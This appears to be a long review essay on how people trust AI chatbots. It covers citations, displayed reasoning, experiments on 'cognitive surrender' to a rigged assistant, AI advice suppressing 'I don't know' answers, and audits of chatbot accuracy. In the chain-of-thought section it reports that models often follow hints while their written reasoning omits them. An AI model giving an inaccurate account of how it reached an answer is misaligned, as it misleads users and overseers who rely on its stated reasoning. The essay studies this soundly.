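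Few participants could have noticed an irrelevant citation, because they had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address and did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's next answers either. People who checked more gave lower ratings, as Baier's idea predicts, but the data can't show whether checking caused their doubts or they checked because they already had them.

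### How often people open sources

People rarely open the sources cited in search summaries. In the browsing records that Chapekis and colleagues analysed, they did so in about 1% of visits. Rates were higher in experiments. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had them, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. In the think-aloud study, with a researcher on the call, the rate was 64%, which suggests that people can check much more than they usually do.

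In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, and Ouyang and Narechania suggest that users treat chatbots as authoritative experts. This suggestion goes beyond the evidence, because a satisfied student may still doubt an answer and 12 students are a small sample.

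For the same paper, one of the researchers scored 1,517 references from July 2025 for qualities such as relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, while those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese model, averaged 11.65. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported that half of the responses from AI search engines lacked supporting citations and that a quarter of the citations were irrelevant. A reader who assumes without checking that a link supports the answer, as someone might have done with the gallstone diet and the Mayo Clinic article, would sometimes be wrong.

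### Chain of thought

Many recent models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This often makes the answer more accurate because it gives the model more computation and partial results to build on. Some products show users the whole text, and others show only a label such as "planning". According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries.

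The chain of thought influences the answer, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how the model reached that answer. To test this, researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer from A to B, but the chain of thought covers only the merits of B, it has left out the reason for the change. Models often follow hints without mentioning them. Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that whether a chain of thought is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, so steps that look sound are limited evidence for the conclusion.

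### The argument against showing it to users

Lack and colleagues argue that companies should not present a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. Phrases such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" resemble a person thinking, and readers who also believe that machines are more capable than humans may take the text for an expert's reasoning and defer to it. They think this deference is unjustified, because the text doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer, and an answer isn't accurate just because the text with it looks like reasoning.

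Lack and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful account would not solve the problem, because it could accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Lack and colleagues argue that doctors should likewise trust an AI system on the basis of good studies of its results, not its explanations. They would keep chain of thought as a way to make models more accurate, but discourage people from asking models for reasons.

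This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and Lack and colleagues accept that chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Some of their evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues as showing that completely random explanatory content can create trust, but it tested web addresses rather than reasoning, and the random ones had a small, uncertain effect.

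### Experiments with displayed reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in US law school entrance exams, with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another also saw summaries of its reasoning, and a third read the full reasoning before they could reveal each answer. Trust averaged 3.61 out of 5 with answers alone, 3.83 with summaries and 3.80 with full reasoning.

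The summaries raised trust without improving performance. People solved an average of 6.11 out of ten problems with them and 6.18 without them. The summaries don't seem to have made people copy the AI more, because the AI got only five problems right and more copying should have lowered scores towards five. The group that read the full reasoning solved only 5.46, which could mean they deferred to the AI more. But that group also used a different model and had to press a button to see each answer, so the reasoning may not have caused the lower score. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems.

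Palod and colleagues measured deference more directly. They showed five groups of 25 people eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and paid them for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
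| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full chain of thought accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences under about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and the increase for right answers is barely larger than that.

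Another of their results fits the worry about deference better. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This comparison isn't randomised, so people may have called a chain of thought helpful because they already believed the answer.

Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the reasoning and on what the reader knows. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found that people checking facts trusted and followed an AI more when its reasoning was correct, but also when it sounded certain. How the reasoning appeared on the screen made no significant difference. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that displayed reasoning led people to make less use of knowledge that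 only they had, which is the kind Lange wants users to weigh against an AI's answer. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that displayed reasoning raises trust, but little that it makes people accept more wrong answers.

### When readers can catch an error

Lack and colleagues' argument about text that looks like reasoning applies less to material that readers can use to test an answer, such as sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, but they were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links could have the opposite effect if they made a wrong answer look well supported.

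For sources to help, readers also have to open them and believe them over the chatbot. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still agreed with it 63% of the time. They gave the right answer the other 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. Some of this difference may be due to the kind of person who opens sources.

Expressions of doubt may encourage people to check sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, describes a 2025 pilot in which people checked the source of 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. When they checked, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. The pilot had only six participants, too few to establish the effect.

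Contradictions help only readers who notice them. Anyone who compares the two population figures can see that Brazil doesn't have two-thirds of South America's people, but a patient could easily miss a contradiction between two statements about how the kidneys clear a drug. Kim and colleagues warn that inconsistencies may be hard to notice in long or technical answers.

A developer could instead show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The researchers call this the only format with both benefits, but in their figures summaries also had both, to a smaller extent. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

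The best combination of sources and explanations also depends on how often the chatbot is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people did best overall with sources and no explanation, because Theta was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both sources and explanations, and 69% with sources alone. Leaving out the explanation would help only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

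## Adopting the chatbot's answer as one's own

Sources and counterarguments can help only readers who are still thinking about the question. Someone who gets a clear answer from a chatbot may stop thinking about it and treat the answer as her own conclusion. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. They ran three experiments to measure it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

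### Offloading and surrender

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to something outside the head, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed research on it in 2016. An accountant who uses a calculator offloads the arithmetic, but the result is still hers because she decides which figures to multiply and would notice if the rent on a small office came to four million pounds a month.

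In cognitive surrender, people hand over the judgement as well. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease, and signs because the reply was yes, has let the chatbot decide. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people do this "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". This is stricter than the paper's definition, which requires only that people accept the answer with minimal scrutiny.

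People can use the same chatbot with or without checking its work. One manager has it draft a budget and checks the totals against her bank statements, while another sends the draft unread. Other cases are harder to classify. A third manager might send a chatbot's translations of her letters without checking them because a bilingual colleague found the first 50 accurate. She gives each letter minimal scrutiny, which fits the definition of surrender, but she has good reason to trust the translations and accepts responsibility for them.

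*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for maths spent less time on problems and retained less knowledge. It says calculators and search engines did not cause such a decline because they left the reasoning to the student, and it attributes the decline with AI to surrender, in which students stop judging the answers. But students who practise less will usually learn less whether or not they judge the answers, so the loss of knowledge is weak evidence of surrender in particular.

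### Two systems and a third

Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, uses puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is five cents. On the two-system account, people get the puzzle right when they notice something is wrong with their first answer and start to deliberate.

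Shaw and Nave object that this account places all thinking inside the head. They add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which is reasoning that software does and people can call on. In their theory, people are offloading when they deliberate with an AI's help, but have surrendered if they only glance at the problem and take the AI's answer, because System 3 has replaced System 2. A surprising answer from an AI can also have the opposite effect by making a person stop and think again.

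The theory predicts that people who surrender will be right when the AI is right and wrong when it is wrong. To test this, Shaw and Nave needed an assistant whose accuracy they could control.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

In all three experiments, people answered seven reworded puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Those with access to AI saw a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. In both cases, it gave a short rationale and sounded confident.

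The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, of whom 121 worked without AI. The other 238 consulted the assistant on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in this experiment and in the third one, which tested incentives and feedback. The figures for puzzles with an assistant include puzzles where people ignored it.

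| Experiment | Without AI | Assistant correct | Assistant faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

A correct assistant therefore raised accuracy by 25 points in the first experiment, and a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (the paper's abstract rounds this to 15). People were also more confident in their answers with AI (77.0%) than without it (65.3%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more faulty answers. They had no feedback, so they didn't know which answers were wrong.

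Some of the extra confidence was justified. If correct and faulty answers had been equally common, people with AI would have solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it, but their confidence was almost 12 points higher. People without AI overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points and people with AI by about 26, so most of the overconfidence would have existed without AI.

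### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the assistant for six puzzles and worked alone on one. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. On the unaided puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was correct and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was faulty.

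In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people under time pressure scored higher with a correct assistant than without one, but the assistant did not clearly reduce the effect of time pressure. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments (1,372 people and 9,593 answers), time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both on unaided puzzles and on puzzles with a correct assistant. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that a correct assistant buffers people against time pressure.

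The time limit also did not clearly make people more willing to accept bad advice. Those who consulted a faulty assistant followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The pooled analysis found that time pressure raised the odds of following a faulty answer rather than correcting it, but the estimate was very imprecise (odds ratio 3.19, plausible range 1.03 to 9.88).

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they asked for the chatbot's answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among people without incentives or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers. People with incentives and feedback were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, though they still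 followed most of the bad advice.

As the table shows, however, incentives and feedback helped people at least as much when they worked alone. People given incentives and feedback did about 19 points worse with a faulty assistant than alone, compared with 12 points worse for people without them. The gap between these two figures is uncertain because each person did only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback made a faulty assistant less harmful overall.

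The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because everyone got both or neither. Jones and colleagues varied feedback alone. In their third experiment, an LLM discussed four questions with each participant and then argued against a correct answer that the participant had given and was, on average, 95% sure of. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% gave in if the LLM had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

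### Trust in AI and thinking style

People who trusted AI more were more affected by the assistant's accuracy. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. But Shaw and Nave, like Yazan and colleagues, measured trust after the task, when people who had caught a mistake might already have lost some trust in AI.

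Two other traits were associated with more resistance: fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with a two-minute test) and need for cognition (a liking for effortful thinking). Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were the hardest to persuade. In the first puzzle experiment, however, such people mainly consulted the assistant less. When they did consult it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its faulty answers.

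People who score well on intelligence tests may reject a chatbot's faulty answer to a puzzle because they can solve the puzzle themselves, not because they are more careful about advice in general. They might believe a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of ibuprofen as readily as anyone else.

### Saying "I don't know"

The puzzle experiments recorded whether people were right or wrong, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answered at all. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants who didn't know an answer could suspend judgement by leaving the question blank or writing that they didn't know.

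The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered wrongly. In the first experiment, people who could ask the model directly suspended judgement on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. In the second experiment, which used recordings of the model's earlier answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%.

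The third experiment (called Study 2 in the paper) had 812 participants. Half of them won ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

The table shows the results for participants with money at stake. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

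| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.3% | 33.4% |
| Wrong | 80.9% | 45.5% |
| Declined | 1.8% | 21.1% |
| Average result per question | −6.4 cents | −1.2 cents |

People with AI lost an average of 10 × (0.809 − 0.173), or 6.4 cents a question, which is about 38 cents over all six. People without AI lost an average of 10 × (0.455 − 0.334), or 1.2 cents a question. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

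Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People without AI were right on 42% of the questions they answered, so they also answered too often. They declined only about a fifth of the questions, even though their average confidence was below 50. Both groups should have said "I don't know" more often, but AI made the problem much worse.

### The prediction about stakes

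Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people suspend judgement more, and that AI would weaken this effect. They registered the prediction in advance and tested it in three experiments, none of which supported it.

In the experiment with confidence ratings, stakes had no significant effect on suspension with or without AI. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, higher stakes raised suspension from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The two increases did not differ significantly, and the data are compatible with AI having reduced the effect of stakes by several percentage points or not at all.

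People could hold back from using the assistant when mistakes cost them even a few cents. With reminders, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But people with the assistant still suspended judgement far less than those without it.

In the final experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. Suspension of judgment fell from 35% to 1% without stakes and from 39% to 7% with them. The effect doesn't depend on people asking for advice.

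Most participants with nothing at stake seem to have copied the AI's answers. The researchers meant all 18 recorded answers to be wrong, but two (a white uniform with blue trim and a green turtle) at least partly matched their list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied every answer would have scored at most about 11%. In the three experiments that measured correctness, people who had AI and nothing at stake scored between 7% and 11%, while people without AI scored about 28%, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

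Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer makes people set a lower threshold for how much they must know before answering. A simpler explanation is that participants may have kept the same threshold and believed they had passed it. People with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, and if that had been their true chance of being right, answering would have earned them 4.7 cents a question. To show that AI lowers the threshold itself, researchers would have to find that people with AI answer more often than people without it at the same level of confidence.

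### Confidence in one's own performance

A person can be sure of a chatbot's answer without thinking that she did well herself or that she would do well without help. Experiments on confidence in single answers don't show whether people hold either belief.

Before their experiment on displayed reasoning, Fernandes and colleagues ran two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, in which participants judged their own scores on similar logic problems (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). In the first, people who used an LLM scored about three points above a standard baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

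AI doesn't explain all of the overestimate, because people overrate themselves without it too, as the unaided participants in the puzzle experiments did. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, people can infer less about their ability from work they did with AI. A beginner's essay usually reads like one, which gives her some idea of her level. If a chatbot helps her write an essay that reads like an expert's, she loses that information.

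Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose in *The LLM Fallacy* that people go further and take what they produce with an LLM as evidence of what they could do alone. A man who writes fluent business letters in Portuguese with a chatbot's help might list Portuguese on his CV and then fail to follow an interview in it. He could make this error even if the letters were perfect. It also differs from surrender, because he could check every sentence with a dictionary and still overrate his Portuguese.

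The proposal is plausible but lacks a direct test. Its evidence comes from patterns in programming, hiring and other work, not from controlled experiments. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how well they did *with* AI, but this doesn't test the proposal, because people can overestimate a joint score and still know they would do badly alone. Researchers would need to have one group work with AI and another without it, ask both to predict their unaided scores, and then give both the same test without AI.

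### What a rigged assistant can show

The participants in these experiments could not have known that the researchers had rigged the assistant or picked questions it would get wrong. Many had probably used chatbots that were usually right. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right. Participants who expected such accuracy had good reason to follow the advice.

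Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But that follows only if people could tell that the tool was unreliable. A driver who follows a road sign that vandals have turned round goes the wrong way without being foolish. The researchers accept that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct. If they did, the same behaviour would earn people money.

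The puzzle results have a similar problem. People who follow advice for any reason will be more accurate with a correct assistant than with a faulty one, yet Shaw and Nave treat this gap as the distinctive sign of surrender. If people replaced their own answer with the assistant's on just under 40% of puzzles and solved 46% of the rest, they would be right on about 67% of puzzles when the assistant was correct and 28% when it was faulty. The actual figures were 71% and 31.5%, so participants did slightly better than they would have if they had followed the assistant at that rate whether or not it was right.

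An accountant with a secretly faulty calculator would get her sums right when it worked and wrong when it didn't, unless the errors were large enough to notice. That is the same kind of gap in accuracy, yet using a calculator is the standard example of offloading. The gap shows how much people relied on the assistant, not how carefully they thought before relying on it.

Shaw and Nave also classify the individual answers people gave after consulting a faulty assistant. They count an answer as surrender if the person followed the assistant, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and got the puzzle right. By this measure, 73.2% of the answers were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the faulty answer but gave another wrong one. This measure too depends on the outcome, so someone who worked through the puzzle for five minutes, made the usual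 mistake and then got the same answer from the assistant would count as having surrendered. That was probably common, because the faulty assistant gave the tempting wrong answer, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

Rejecting an AI's advice isn't a reliable sign of good judgement either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode an AI on 30.5% of decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so overriding was more than twice as likely to add an error as to fix one.

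Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Shaw told the Wharton School's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that it is an open question when outsourcing their thinking is good for people. Their experiments show that people often follow a chatbot's wrong answers and feel confident about them, but not that people stopped thinking or that following the chatbot was a mistake given what they knew.

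### A third system or ordinary advice

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before chatbots existed. In the usual set-up, the judge-advisor system, a person answers a question, hears an adviser's answer and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes how researchers apply this set-up to AI. These researchers count reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

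Research on human advisers already accounts for most of the results. People follow advice more when they think the adviser is reliable and when they are unsure of their own answer, and less once they learn that the adviser has been wrong. Explaining this doesn't require a third system of thought, because the two-system account already covers both deliberating about whether to trust a chatbot and having an intuition that it is right.

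In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also seemed to examine an LLM's claims when they had some relevant knowledge. In the first two experiments, participants first discussed a question they had felt confident about, and they adopted the LLM's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. On the questions they were least sure about, whether the answer was true made no detectable difference. This suggests that people may accept wrong answers because they lack the knowledge to reject them, rather than because they have given up trying. The comparison was exploratory, though, and the difference on the first question did not reappear in the third experiment.

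A third system would explain more than ordinary advice-taking if people treated an AI differently from a human adviser who seemed equally good. Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser, but Jones and colleagues included one and gave people feedback after each question. An LLM that had been right in all four earlier rounds persuaded people 90% of the time in the last round, compared with 51% for a human with the same record. When the adviser had been right in only half the earlier rounds, the figures were 55% for the LLM and 45% for the human. People gave the LLM more credit for a perfect record, but much of its advantage disappeared once they had seen it make mistakes. That looks more like a high opinion of an adviser than a separate way of thinking. The LLM also wrote longer messages, which may have made its arguments better.

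The theory does capture how easy it has become to get advice on everything. Shaw points out in the Wharton Executive Education article that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available. People who can consult a chatbot at any moment might stop forming their own views before they ask, and experiments with seven puzzles or six film questions can't detect that change.

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a term-long team project, using surveys and group discussions. Some students said they relied on AI more and more until they couldn't understand the program they had built, which made them rely on AI even more. Others kept or regained control by learning the underlying technology, asking the AI to work in small steps they could test, and editing its plans before it wrote any code. These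 are students' own accounts from one course, and no group worked without AI for comparison. But they describe people losing the ability to judge the AI's work, which fits the word "surrender" better than getting a puzzle wrong does. The researchers learned of this only from what students wrote and said in their own words, not from the surveys' multiple-choice questions.

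## When trust in a chatbot is too high

Some of those students could no longer judge the AI's work, but that alone doesn't show they trusted it too much. A patient who can't assess his doctor's reasoning about ibuprofen still has good reason to take her advice. If chatbots now know more than most of their users, people who accept their answers without checking may also be sensible.

### The case for deferring

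The argument for deferring to chatbots has two premises. One is that a person should defer to a source that is right more often than she is. The other is that current chatbots are right more often than lay users on many questions. If both are true, lay users should defer to chatbots on those questions, and doing so isn't over-trust.

The premise about deference rests on the track-record argument described earlier, which works unless a person can tell when the source is wrong. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that chatbot users mostly can't, so a user who rejects every answer that looks doubtful will lose many good ones. People often cite this inability as a reason to distrust chatbots, but it is also a reason for users not to follow their hunches.

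Reliability also varies between questions, though this may matter less than it seems. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of everyday questions and 45% of unusual ones, while a user is right on 60% of both. If four in five of her questions are everyday ones, the chatbot is right 85% of the time. She would be right 88% of the time if she deferred on everyday questions and trusted herself on the others. If she can't tell the two kinds apart and always defers, her accuracy is only three percentage points lower.

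Whether someone should defer to a chatbot depends on how much mistakes cost as well as how often they happen. Suppose a mistake on an everyday question costs a user $10, and a mistake on an unusual one, such as whether two medicines are safe together, costs $1,000. Over 100 questions, her mistakes would cost $11,040 if she always deferred to the chatbot and $8,320 if she always relied on herself. She would be wrong far more often on her own but lose less, so to justify deferring, a source has to be better where mistakes are expensive as well as right more often overall.

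She can also ask someone else. If getting the right answer from a pharmacist takes $20 worth of her time, asking about all 20 unusual questions would cost $400 and prevent $11,000 worth of mistakes. To do this, she only needs to recognise which mistakes would be serious, which is often much easier than knowing which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

The premise about accuracy compares the chatbot with the user's own knowledge, but the user would often have consulted another source. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to ask what the alternative is, since most voters won't spend hours researching candidates. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but he thought AI tools were becoming more accurate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots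 debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. That leaves many failures, but one expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

### How reliable the answers are now

A chatbot that admits what it doesn't know is safer to defer to than one that guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of both knowledge and guessing, developed for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including health and law.

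Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered partially, or declined. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort is 4%.

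Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. On the rest, the first gives a wrong answer 4% of the time and the second 59% of the time, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first is wrong on about 1% of all questions, so about 98% of the answers it gives are right. The second is wrong on about 18%, so only about 80% of its answers are right. Someone who accepts every answer would rarely be misled by the first model but would be misled by about one in five of the second model's answers, even though both get the same number of questions right. The first model would also leave that person without an answer far more often.

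The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, gets 79% of questions right. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. About 87% of the answers it gives are right, leaving out partial answers. This probably understates its reliability in everyday use, because the questions are specialised and the firm behind the test has removed ones that had become too easy. The test also measures only what models remember, whereas many chatbots can look things up.

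Chatbots that look things up can still give wrong answers. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, researchers working for a nonprofit put popular Google searches to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The answers averaged about ten citations each. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of an October sample of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated factual statement. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

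About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic partly attributed Claude's results to the fact that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

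Claude did worst on voting rules, even though a Claude model leads the Artificial Analysis test for accuracy. The two tests may have used different models, but a user still can't assume that the best chatbot overall is the best one for her question. The chatbots also failed more often in Spanish, giving no usable answer to 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

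The share of bad answers also depends on what researchers count as bad. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbot answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer may still give the right deadline.

A voter can get the registration deadline from her election office instead of relying on a chatbot or her memory. If she misses the deadline, she may be unable to vote. A chatbot that is right 86% of the time may be more accurate about the rules than she is, but she would be trusting it too much if she didn't take a minute to check the date with the office.

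### What health audits measure

Tests of health advice are harder to turn into an everyday error rate, because researchers often choose cases likely to cause mistakes. For *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), researchers collected mistakes that LLMs had made in medical conversations and tried to reproduce them, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the test questions. They reproduced 74.1% of the mistakes about patient safety and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), but only 35.8% of those about medical knowledge. When both models avoided a mistake, the researchers could make the question harder, so these figures don't show how often patients get bad advice. They do suggest that a chatbot's knowledge of medical facts is a poor guide to how well it judges urgency.

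The form of a test can affect the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent triage failures come from the way researchers ask the question. A test can also make the task too easy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical tests usually give the model a well-organised case, whereas a patient may not know which symptoms matter. A model can do well on such tests without being able to ask a patient the right questions first. The paper also cites 2026 research in which public chatbots still gave some unsafe answers to patients' questions.

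### Why old audits can't settle the matter

People over-trust a chatbot when their trust exceeds its reliability, and both can change. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a version of the test without the easiest questions. The tendency to guess can change even faster. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

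Suppose that in early 2025 people were on average 85% confident in a chatbot's answers, but only 65% of the answers were right. Their trust was 20 percentage points too high. If they now have the same confidence in a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their trust is slightly too low. Even a careful audit of the older model can't show whether people trust chatbots too much today. To find out, researchers have to both test a new model's accuracy and measure how much people trust it on the same questions.

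A new model also isn't necessarily more reliable than the one before it. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is higher than the 51% reported for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between, so the two figures don't show that the newer model guesses more, but they are no evidence that it guesses less.

Researchers may not know exactly what they have tested. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the last training dates of the commercial models were unavailable. Other studies test a model through a developer's interface as a stand-in for the public chatbot. An audit is most useful when it names the product, the model and the date of testing, so readers can judge whether the findings still apply.

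### The Oxford trial

Even a current audit leaves out what happens when people use the answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. One scenario described a student with a sudden, severe headache on a night out.

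Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

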